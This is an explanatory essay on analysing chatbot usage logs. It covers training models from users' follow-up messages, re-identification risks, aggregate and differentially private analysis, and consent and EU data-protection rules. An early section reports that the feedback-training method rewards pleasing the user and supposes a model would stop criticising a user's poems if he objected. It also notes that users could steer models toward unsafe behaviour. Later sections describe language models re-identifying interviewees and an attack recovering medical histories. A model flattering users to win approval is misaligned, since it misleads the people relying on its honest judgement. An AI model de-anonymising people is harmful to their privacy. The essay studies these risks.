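A thumbs-down shows that someone was unhappy, while "too long, and his name is Tom" shows why. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train models on such messages directly. They take an answer from a log and show the model the original request together with the user's next message, as a hint about what the user wanted. They then measure how likely the model would be to write each word of the old answer with and without the hint. The training signal for each word is

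*log (probability with the hint ÷ probability without it).*

Training doesn't require anyone to decide whether the user was satisfied. If the hint lowers the probability of the word that opens a second anecdote from 20% to 5%, the signal is log(0.05/0.20), or about −1.4, and training makes that word less likely in similar toasts. If the next message has nothing to do with the answer, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing from it.

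Researchers trained several small models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that others had selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests. Its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its creative writing score rose from 13.7 to 16.2. When trained on randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B improved less, and its score on hard maths and coding requests fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4. The smaller Qwen3-4B got worse at these hard requests even with the selected conversations.

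The method uses much more information than a button press provides, but it still assumes that the user is right. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, it trains the model to maximise the reward of the person it is talking to, as expressed in their replies. In simulations, the model quickly learned to give casual answers to a user who wanted them, then switched to formal ones when the user's preference changed. It would presumably also learn to stop criticising a user's poems if he objected every time. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, and suggest that adding principles to the hint might help.

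Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, call a related problem the Signal-or-Noise Dilemma. When a correction is very different from what the model expected, the user may know something the model doesn't, such as a groom's name, or may be mistaken or biased, as when a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. They argue that a model which learns only from its own logs can't, even in theory, tell these cases apart. They therefore train the model directly only on corrections close to what it would have predicted. For surprising ones, they train a separate critic, which suggests changes to the main model's drafts without changing the model itself. This limits the damage from bad corrections, but someone still has to find out whether the user or the model was right.

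## How much private information do these methods need, and how can it be protected?

To find out whether a user or a model was right, someone may have to read the conversation, which could be about an illness or a divorce. Analysts can often infer what users want without reading the conversations, but they still need some personal information.

| What the analyst compares | What the log has to contain |
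|---|---|
| The same user under different conditions | An identifier that stays the same from visit to visit |
| Congested moments or outages with other moments | The time of each request, often to the second |
| Regions that got a feature early with regions that got it late | Location, usually just the country |
| Requests for the same kind of task | The text of each request, or a description of it |

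Many studies need several kinds of private information at once. To study waiting times, Chen and colleagues used each WildChat reply's timestamp, recorded to the second, and the recipient's hashed IP address. On compar:IA, they also needed the wording of prompts to work out which answers the server could have replayed.

The text of the messages can be the most sensitive part of a usage log. *RAW* measures how users react when a chatbot refuses a request. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, which creates a natural experiment. To compare similar prompts, the study describes each one with 1,024 numbers for its meaning and one score for its potential harm. In 7 of the 13 main comparisons, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. Models mostly refuse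 risky requests, so the study relied on a restricted version of WildChat containing messages that the public version leaves out.

The analysis also required knowing which conversations came from the same person. In one WildChat comparison, refusals seemed to make users 8 points more likely to continue, which *RAW* attributes to persistent users retrying refused requests. Grouping conversations by user identifier gave an uncertainty range of −6 to +22 points, so the increase could easily be due to chance. Without identifiers, an analyst would have to count one person's retries as independent evidence.

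### How users become identifiable

The details that make a comparison convincing also make people easier to identify. The 4.4 million WildChat replies that Chen and colleagues analysed cover about 27 months, an average of one reply every 16 seconds. If a coworker noticed exactly when you used the site, they could use the timestamp to find your conversation, and then a stable identifier to find all your others. If the log gave only the hour, they would have about 220 replies to search.

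Better identifiers also make data harder to share. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* follows users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot through their account logins and cookies, which identify people far more reliably than WildChat's scrambled IP addresses. But the researchers can't release the Copilot data, so they repeated their analysis on WildChat so that others could check it.

People reveal a lot in what they write, even when identifiers are removed. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found deeply personal disclosures in WildChat, although WildChat's creators had used software to remove details such as names and email addresses. According to Gupta and colleagues, the creators removed more details after researchers alerted them.

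Researchers have already re-identified people from published transcripts. In December 2025, Anthropic released interviews that its AI interviewer had conducted with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) showed that widely available language models with web search could re-identify some of the 125 scientists interviewed. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) also re-identified participants. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, who wrote it, say their system does what would take a human investigator hours. Interviews about someone's work probably contain more clues to their identity than a typical chat. However, these attacks worked on ordinary text, whereas earlier ones, such as one on film ratings released by Netflix, needed structured data.

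Removing the identifier doesn't always prevent a company from linking a person's conversations either. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether a company could match anonymous chats to users it already knew, using only the text. They correctly matched at least one chat for 50–75% of about 30 coding-assistant users, and for up to 10% of WildChat users. At the same setting, they wrongly matched about 10% of people the company didn't know. On WildChat, a company with equal numbers of known and unknown users would therefore make at least as many false matches as correct ones. Rewriting messages to hide names and writing style barely helped, perhaps because people keep returning to the same subjects.

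### What an inferred goal gives away

An inferred goal can be more sensitive than any of the messages it was inferred from. Suppose someone opens a companion chatbot every night, keeps using it when responses are slowest, and keeps paying after the price doubles. A choice model would estimate that this person values the service very highly. An advertiser could guess from that estimate that the person is lonely, even if they never mentioned it.

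For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected 1.24 million messages from ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About 34.5% of the messages contained personal information. The researchers removed messages in which people described themselves, then asked a language model to infer each user's country, gender and age group from the rest. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, where 1 is perfect.

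The model also misclassified half the women as men and didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A company that infers goals from behaviour could likewise expose some users and misjudge others, and neither group would see the inference or be able to correct it.

### Publishing only groups

One way to reduce these risks is to publish only descriptions of groups of conversations. Anthropic's system for this, introduced in *Clio* (2024) and now called Anthropic Insights, uses one AI model to summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The system then groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or users. Another model describes each remaining group, and a final one checks the description for private information.

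In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups use the system on about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only categories and percentages (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). They could test their questions first on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. But WildChat's users are more casual than Claude's, and some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data, errors that nobody could catch by reading the conversations.

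Labelling errors can also hide a real effect. Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of satisfied users and 90% of dissatisfied ones. If an update raises satisfaction by 5 points, the labels will show a rise of only 4 points. The system also discards small groups, so an analyst can't learn whether an update helped people who made unusual requests.

Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published groups and failed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). But an attack described in *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) recovered the medical history from up to 65% of invented medical chats in a local copy of Anthropic's system. Anthropic considers such an attack on the real system possible but extremely difficult.

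### Sending the analysis to the data

A company can also keep the log and run analyses for outside researchers. The researchers would write a program, test it on public data, and get back only the result, such as the effect of a slow reply on follow-up questions. The program could use exact times and identifiers that the researchers never see.

Companies can also limit their own access to the data. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which language models summarise records inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer designed to hide its contents even from the computer's operator.

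The drawback of sending in a program is that researchers can't look for oddities in the records. On compar:IA, for example, a single visitor identifier covers 50,628 conversations, because everyone without a stored cookie shares it. The researchers who studied waiting times could see this and adjust for it. Someone who had sent in a program might have treated all those conversations as coming from one visitor.

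Results can also reveal what a single user did. Suppose a company reports that 39 of 100 users asked a follow-up question, then deletes one user's data and reports 38 of 99. Anyone who knows whose data the company deleted can work out that this user asked a follow-up question.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise to the results. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Take any two datasets that differ only in that one contains an extra record. For every set *S* of possible results,

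*probability of a result in S from one dataset ≤ e^ε × (probability of a result in S from the other) + δ.*

The number *ε*, often called the privacy budget, limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. Including a record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely if *ε* is 1, and at most 1.1 times as likely if *ε* is 0.1. The number *δ* is a small allowance for exceptions to this limit, and it can be zero.

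Suppose a company wants to publish the share of *n* users who ask a follow-up question, counting each user once. Changing one person's answer moves this share by at most 1/*n*. The usual method, given in *On Improving the Composition Privacy Loss in Differential Privacy* (2024), is to divide the largest possible change by *ε* and use the answer as the scale of the noise:

*noise scale = 1 ÷ (n × ε).*

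The noise is drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and its average size equals the distribution's scale. The table compares this noise with sampling error, the chance variation from studying these users and not others, for a case where 39% of users ask a follow-up question.

| Users | Noise when *ε* = 1 | Noise when *ε* = 0.1 | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 points | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
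| 100 | 1 point | 10 points | 4.9 points |

With 100 users and an *ε* of 1, the privacy noise is about as large as the effect of doubling the wait on compar:IA. But the sampling error is much larger, so a study this small couldn't detect that effect even without the noise. With 10,000 users, the noise hardly matters.

Noise becomes a bigger problem when a company publishes many results about the same people, because the privacy budgets add up. To publish 100 rates for the same 10,000 users within a total *ε* of 1, the company could give each rate a budget of 0.01. Each rate would then have a percentage point of noise.

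### Users with many messages

The calculation also changes if the company averages over messages instead of users. Suppose one person sent 500 of the 10,000 messages in a log. That person could change the average by up to 5 points, so protecting them with an *ε* of 1 requires noise with a scale of 5 points. Protecting each message separately with an *ε* of 1 requires a scale of only 0.01 points, but the person's combined *ε* across all 500 messages is then 500, which provides no meaningful protection.

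The company could use at most five messages from each user. If that still left about 10,000 messages, the noise would fall to 0.05 points. But heavy users would count for less, and if they were more patient than others, the result would understate how patient users are overall. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) gives ways to choose a limit that balances this bias against the noise.

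*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) applies a similar limit to summaries of text. The method measures how much each of a user's texts contributes to topics fixed in advance, adds up the contributions, and scales down any total that is too large. Razeghi tested this user-level protection on Amazon and Yelp reviews, not on chats.

### How accurate is private analysis of chats?

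Liu and colleagues built a system called Urania that groups conversations much as Clio does, but adds noise and describes each group using only common keywords. They compared it with a similar system without privacy noise on LMSYS conversations. Urania captured 72% of the topics at its weakest privacy setting but only 8% at its strongest, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The privacy budgets for the separate steps add up to an *ε* of about 17 at the weakest setting and 5 at the strongest. Since e^17 is about 24 million, the weakest setting offers almost no formal protection.

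SHIP, a newer system from Chen, Ni and colleagues, instead sorts conversations into categories such as topic and type of task, then publishes an artificial table with similar statistics. With an *ε* of 1, an AI model using only this table correctly answered 63.0% of questions about WildChat. It answered 45.3% correctly using the best earlier method and 6.0% using Urania, which wasn't designed for such detailed questions. The reference answers came from categories organised the same way as SHIP's, which may have favoured it.

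SHIP's accuracy was 73% for questions about one feature of the conversations but 53% for questions that combined several. This is a serious limitation for causal work, which has to combine at least two features, a condition and an outcome. Allowing less noise didn't help. Overall accuracy was 58.7% with an *ε* of 10, so many of the errors probably come from how the system sorts conversations. Even at that setting, SHIP couldn't recover the order of topics in long conversations, which is the kind of information an analyst would need to infer goals from a series of choices.

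Google has also used Urania on its own users' conversations. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making or editing images, with a total *ε* of at most 0.04. They could report, for example, that nearly 80% of the social and viral conversations involved images of people, but the noise prevented precise comparisons of how people worded their requests in different categories.

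Their guarantee covers single conversations. Including one conversation can make any result at most 4% more likely, but including 100 from the same person could make a result up to 55 times as likely. Urania and SHIP also protect single conversations, so their guarantees are also weaker for people with many conversations in the sample.

### Which comparisons are still possible?

| Comparison | Publishing only groups | Company runs the analysis | Company also adds noise |
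|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after a new model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with many users |
| Early and late regions | Yes, if the groups are split by region | Yes | Yes, in large regions |
| Congested and quiet moments | Only if the company labels each delay | Yes | Yes, if congestion changes waits a lot |
| The same user at different times | No | Yes | Yes, with a limit per user |
| Accounts just above and below a threshold | Only if both groups are large | Yes | Often not, because few accounts are close to it |

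The first comparison has already worked with published groups. Anthropic gave METR, which evaluates AI models, a sample of coding conversations from before and after a model release. METR's early results suggest that newer models save users more time. But Anthropic says it would reconsider its privacy protections before supporting research that follows people over time.

Differential privacy can work well even when an analysis follows individual users over time. Suppose the company calculates how much more often each user asks a follow-up question after fast replies than after slow ones, then publishes only the average. Each user's difference lies between −1 and 1, so one person can change the average of *n* users by at most 2/*n*. With 10,000 users and an *ε* of 1, the added noise is about 0.02 percentage points, regardless of how many messages each person sent.

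Instrumental-variable estimates are more sensitive to noise, because a weak instrument magnifies noise just as it magnifies bias. With 0.1 points of noise, the estimated effect of a slow reply will be off by 0.3 points if congestion slows an extra 30% of replies, but by 5 points if it slows only an extra 2%. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Two-Stage Gradient Descent for Instrumental Variable Regression*, developed what they believe is the first differentially private version of instrumental-variable regression. Their method limits each record's influence and adds noise in both stages, but they point out that weak instruments make the problem harder.

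Reweighting causes a similar problem. In the example where only 10 coders got a short answer, one of them could move the estimate by 5 points, so the noise would also need a scale of 5 points. Capping the weights would reduce the noise needed but add some bias.

Controlling for the text of a request doesn't necessarily require more noise. *Model Agnostic Differentially Private Causal Inference* (2025) points out that earlier methods add noise to the models that adjust for confounders, so more complex models need more noise. Adding noise to these models is unnecessary if the company releases only the final estimate.

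*Differentially Private Estimation of Weighted Average Treatment Effects for Binary Outcomes* (2024) shows one way to do this for yes/no outcomes. The analyst splits the data into separate groups, estimates the effect in each, and adds noise only to the combined result. If all of a user's records go into the same group, that user can affect only one of the estimates. With 100 groups and an *ε* of 1, the noise would be about 2 percentage points, because each estimate can change by at most 2, which moves the average by at most 0.02. With 1,000 groups, the noise would be about 0.2 percentage points, but each group might then be too small for a model to adjust properly for the text.

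## Can people consent to experiments nobody planned?

Adding noise can hide what one person did, but it doesn't settle whether that person would have agreed to the analysis. Researchers can't ask for consent to a natural experiment beforehand. A consent form on compar:IA couldn't have mentioned Chen and colleagues' study of instant answers, because nobody had planned the bug that caused those answers.

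Even if an outage is unplanned, the company plans the analysis, so it could ask users for permission after the outage and before anyone studies it. By then, some users will have left. Suppose 100 users got a slow reply and 20 of them never came back, while 100 others got a fast reply and 10 never came back. If the company then asks for permission inside the chatbot, it reaches only the 170 people who stayed, and their records show nobody leaving after a slow reply.

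### Two views of old records

On one view, analysing existing records does nothing to the people in them, because the slow replies have already happened. Such analysis can also expose harm, as in the study that used ChatGPT's outages to test whether copying its solutions hurt students' later work. If such studies needed every user's permission, a company could block research into its own product by pointing to the users who hadn't agreed.

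On the other view, someone who asks for a wedding toast shares her sister's name to get a toast. An analyst can infer from her behaviour something she never disclosed and may not know herself, such as how much she would pay before giving up. If the company then trains a model on that information or sets prices with it, it is using her data for something she didn't agree to.

These views are partly about different things. The first is right that the analysis can't make the original delay worse. But if a company learns that people who write late at night keep paying after a price rise, and then charges them more, it has used the old records to make a new intervention. Publishing the average effect of a slow reply affects any one person much less, even if the calculation is the same.

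### What carries over from the Facebook study

The best-known dispute about research on unsuspecting users is about a planned experiment. Discover's *Facebook experiments on users faces blowback* reports that Facebook altered people's news feeds for one week in January 2012 to find out whether emotions spread between users. The Cornell Daily Sun (2014) puts the number of users at 689,003. People who saw fewer negative posts then used slightly more positive words. Facebook and two Cornell researchers published the results in June 2014.

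Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, part of a textbook on social research, gives the two main objections to Facebook's emotional contagion experiment: users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms, and no outsider had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. Facebook argued that users agree to experiments when they accept its terms.

Cornell's review board decided that the Facebook study did not need its review. *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* reproduces a statement in which the university said that Facebook had conducted the research and that Cornell's professor had seen only the results, not the data. According to remarks reprinted by Retraction Watch, an editor at the journal told a reporter that the researchers had described the approval as covering a "pre-existing dataset". But The Cornell Daily Sun reported that the Cornell researchers had also taken part in initial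 discussions, so they may have done more than work with existing records.

The objection to manipulating people doesn't apply to an outage, but the objections about consent and review still apply in full, and review is even less likely when the data already exist. Old A/B tests are most like the Facebook study because they assigned users at random, which is also why they are so useful to analysts. The objection to manipulation still applies to these tests, even if the logs are analyzed a year later as "existing data".

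### Do people object to experiments as such?

Some of the anger at Facebook may have been about experimenting at all. Michelle Meyer and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 5,873 people. Nautilus' *Our aversion to A/B testing on humans is dangerous* describes the method. Each person read about a leader who introduced one policy for everyone, introduced another for everyone, or tested the two against each other before choosing. They then rated how appropriate the decision was.

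In *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?*, Collins quotes the researchers' finding that people often approved of either policy for everyone but disapproved of a test comparing the two. This happened even in stories where chance decided each recipient's treatment whichever option the leader chose.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, disagree, arguing that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike its worst condition. If half the readers object only to policy A and the other half only to policy B, a test of both could upset everyone, even if nobody minds experiments. They tested seven of the nine original scenarios, and the aversion disappeared in all seven once they corrected what they saw as a statistical error.

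In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, Heck, Chabris, Meyer and colleagues (2020) report that some people seem to object to the comparison itself.

This is only indirect evidence about natural experiments, because the stories described a decision to run a test, not a later analysis of existing records. If people mainly dislike unequal treatment by chance, they should dislike a random server queue just as much, whether or not anyone studies it. If they dislike being studied without being asked, they should object to an analyst who finds the queue in a log a year later as much as to one who created it.

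### What the rules allow

The Common Rule, the main set of American rules on research ethics, covers research with federal funding. The version in force since 2019 exempts some studies of existing records, for instance when researchers record the information so that nobody is readily identifiable, don't contact the people concerned and don't try to re-identify them. Many studies of public chat logs would probably qualify for this exemption. The Common Rule usually doesn't cover a company that analyses its own log with its own money.

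Purpose matters more in European law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose can't freely use it for another, a principle called purpose limitation. Each use also needs a legal basis. Consent is one basis, but another, "legitimate interest", doesn't require asking anyone.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data-protection regulators, described three tests a company must pass to rely on legitimate interest for AI models (Opinion 28/2024; EDPB, 2024). The company's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The company must need the personal data, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same purpose. And the interests of the people in the data must not outweigh its own.

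A company that wants to know how long users will wait for an answer probably passes the first test. It may fail the second if totals without identifiers would answer the question. The third depends heavily on what users could reasonably expect, and the EDPB warns that a mention in a privacy policy doesn't by itself create that expectation. The EDPB also considers whether a company uses a person's data only to adapt that person's service or to change the service for everybody. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's highest court doubted that "product improvement" could justify processing data on Meta's scale when users couldn't reasonably expect it.

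Reusing data is easier to justify for research. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft adopted on 15 April for public consultation, presumes that such reuse is compatible with the original purpose. The researcher still needs a legal basis, and the work must qualify as scientific research, which the EDPB judges by six factors: a systematic method, ethical standards, verifiability, independence, the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and the potential to contribute something new.

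The EDPB's summary for organisations, *Scientific research* (2026), contrasts such work with "purely an internal data analytics exercise". A published study of how delays affect chatbot users would probably count as research, but the same calculation done in-house to find the slowest service people will tolerate probably wouldn't. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The European Data Protection Board releases new guidelines* notes that commercial research can qualify, but internal analytics done solely for marketing can't. Cuatrecasas' *Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research* says that if a research project turns commercial, the organisation has to reassess compatibility.

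Meta objected in the consultation that the GDPR defines research broadly and doesn't contain the six factors. This is a reasonable reading of the wording, since the preamble expressly includes privately funded research and technological development. But without some limit, any company could call its price tests scientific research.

### A reform in progress

The European Commission proposed changing these rules in November 2025. According to a Council of the EU paper, the proposal would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI systems, and would give people an unconditional right to object. The Council, which represents the member states, still opposed the idea in its April 2026 draft, as reported in Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. It had accepted a version by 21 October, when it announced its position in *Digital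 rulebook* (2026).

Commentators disagree about how much that version would change. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out that many AI companies already rely on legitimate interest, and that they would still have to weigh it against users' interests. *AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, argues that the text assumes in advance that the company's interest wins, even for chats people typed decades ago, and that its safeguards merely repeat duties that apply anyway. The right to object also looks weaker than in the Commission's plan, because the Council refers to the GDPR's existing right, which people have to justify by their particular situation. EDRi (2026), a digital-rights network, had warned in March that such a rule could marginalise consent.

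Under another of the Council's changes, a log with names replaced by codes wouldn't count as personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people in it. Few outside researchers could be sure they meet this condition, because language models are now good at re-identifying people from their writing.

None of this is law yet. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council will follow. Parliament is divided over what counts as research. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) reports that one of the two members leading the work would limit the definition to independent research in the public interest, that the other prefers a broader one, and that some members want to exclude AI development altogether. Britain has already chosen a broad definition. Its data regulator updated its guidance, *The research,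 archiving and statistics provisions* (ICO, 2026), on 18 November, and the guidance covers anything "reasonably described as scientific", commercial or not.

### What users have agreed to

Companies' own terms also limit what ends up in a log. Under terms announced in August 2025, Anthropic lets users of its consumer plans choose whether it may train on their chats. It keeps chats for up to five years if the user agrees, and for about 30 days otherwise. OpenAI's terms that year let it train on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out. Once human reviewers had seen a Gemini chat, Google kept it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it.

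Terms that tie how long chats are kept to whether users agree to training can distort research unrelated to training. If a company keeps chats for years when users agree and for a month when they don't, an analyst who wants to know what people ask a year after a bad answer can study only those who agreed.

Many users don't know what they have agreed to, so it is hard to call their consent informed. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trains on those conversations.

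Zou, who works at the company Profound, also measured what people would pay for better terms. In June 2026, each participant was shown six pairs of imaginary subscription plans and could choose one plan from each pair or neither. The plans varied randomly in monthly price and in whether humans review conversations, whether the company trains on them, and whether answers contain sponsored content. Zou used a logit model to turn the choices into dollar values.

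| What users would pay to avoid | Average per month | Non-sensitive tasks | Highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | Little difference | Little difference |
| Training | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

The ranking is more believable than the dollar amounts. Together the three features come to $20.63 a month, yet only 18% of participants had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Such plans may not have been available, but people also spend hypothetical money more freely. Zou describes the figures as relative valuations and gives no margins of error for them. The estimates also leave out every choice of "neither", including those made by people who would rather have no assistant than an intrusive one.

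If the order is right, people would mind a log analysis much less when a program reads the conversations and researchers see only totals. But none of the plans mentioned inferring people's goals or using those goals to set prices, so we don't know what users would pay to avoid that.

### When the people who refuse are different

The EDPB's 2024 opinion suggests offering an unconditional opt-out before any processing starts. This gives people more control but also changes who is in the data. In Zou's survey, people who knew their assistant's training policy used more protective tools, such as temporary chats and history deletion. So did people who were younger or more worried, and people with more sensitive tasks. This suggests that refusers wouldn't be a random sample, although using these tools isn't the same as refusing to take part in research.

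The resulting error is easy to write down:

*bias = share who refuse × (effect among those who agree − effect among those who refuse).*

Suppose a slow reply lowers the chance of a follow-up question by 10 percentage points among people who consent to the use of their logs. Among people who refuse, it lowers the chance by only 2 points, because they ask more about debts and illnesses and badly need an answer. If 20% of people refuse, the remaining logs show a drop of 10 points, but the average drop across all users is 8.4 points.

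If the company instead left people out unless they agreed, perhaps 80% would be missing. With the same difference between the groups, the true average would be 3.6 points, while the log would still show 10. The difference would probably shrink, because many of the missing people would have ignored the question rather than refused. Still, opt-in consent, which respects users most, may also produce the least representative log.

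Opt-outs can also look like a change in behaviour. Suppose 200 of a chatbot's 1,000 users care a lot about privacy and ask a follow-up question after 60% of replies, while the other 800 do so after 35%. The overall rate is 40%. The company then releases a new model and new data terms in the same week, and half of the privacy-minded users opt out. The rate in the log falls to 37.8%, though nobody's behaviour has changed. An analyst can avoid attributing the drop to the new model by comparing only people who are in the log both before and after, provided the company records when people opted out.

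### Asking earlier, telling later

Tiered consent would let people agree to some uses and refuse others. Someone might allow published research but not model training, or model training but not personalized pricing. The EDPB's draft accepts "broad consent" to a whole area of study when nobody can foresee the details of the research. In one of its examples, patients at a hospital network agree to future research in certain fields of medicine. An ethics committee reviews each project, and the consent lapses after five years.

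An AI service could ask new users whether researchers may study how changes in speed, price and model affect them. Their consent would cover unexpected outages. The data would also include people who leave after a slow reply, because they would already have answered. People who refused would still be missing, but the outage couldn't have caused their refusal, so the comparison between slow and fast replies would be fair for everyone who agreed. The weakness is that many new users would tick whatever box gets them to the chatbot soonest.

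The EDPB also describes "dynamic consent", where researchers ask again for each new project. This makes consent more specific, but in a natural experiment researchers would be asking after the unplanned change, when some people have left and others are annoyed.

Telling users afterward has the same problem, though it is much better than never telling them. Facebook's users found out about the 2012 experiment more than two years later. A company could announce a planned analysis, wait a month and remove anyone who objects. The EDPB's 2024 opinion similarly suggests leaving time between collecting training data and using it. The draft research guidelines would let researchers refuse to erase someone's data if erasing it would seriously impair the study. Removing one user out of 10,000 would hardly ever do that, so the exception should rarely apply to large logs.

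A data trust would take more of the decision away from the company. Independent trustees would control access to people's data and have a duty to act in those people's interests. They could approve a study of whether a chatbot harms students and reject one meant to find customers who can be charged more. Trustees also have time to read proposals, unlike most users. But millions of users want different things, so the trustees would need a way to find out what they want. A company also has little reason to give up control of its log unless the law requires it.

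Independent review is easier to introduce, and the EDPB lists it among the safeguards for research. It will miss a lot if the need for review depends on who handles the data, as it did at Cornell. It would be better to base the decision on how the results will be used. A study that publishes averages could get a quick check of its privacy protections. A plan to train a model on inferred goals, or to charge people according to them, should get a full review, even if every record is years old and no outside researcher is involved.
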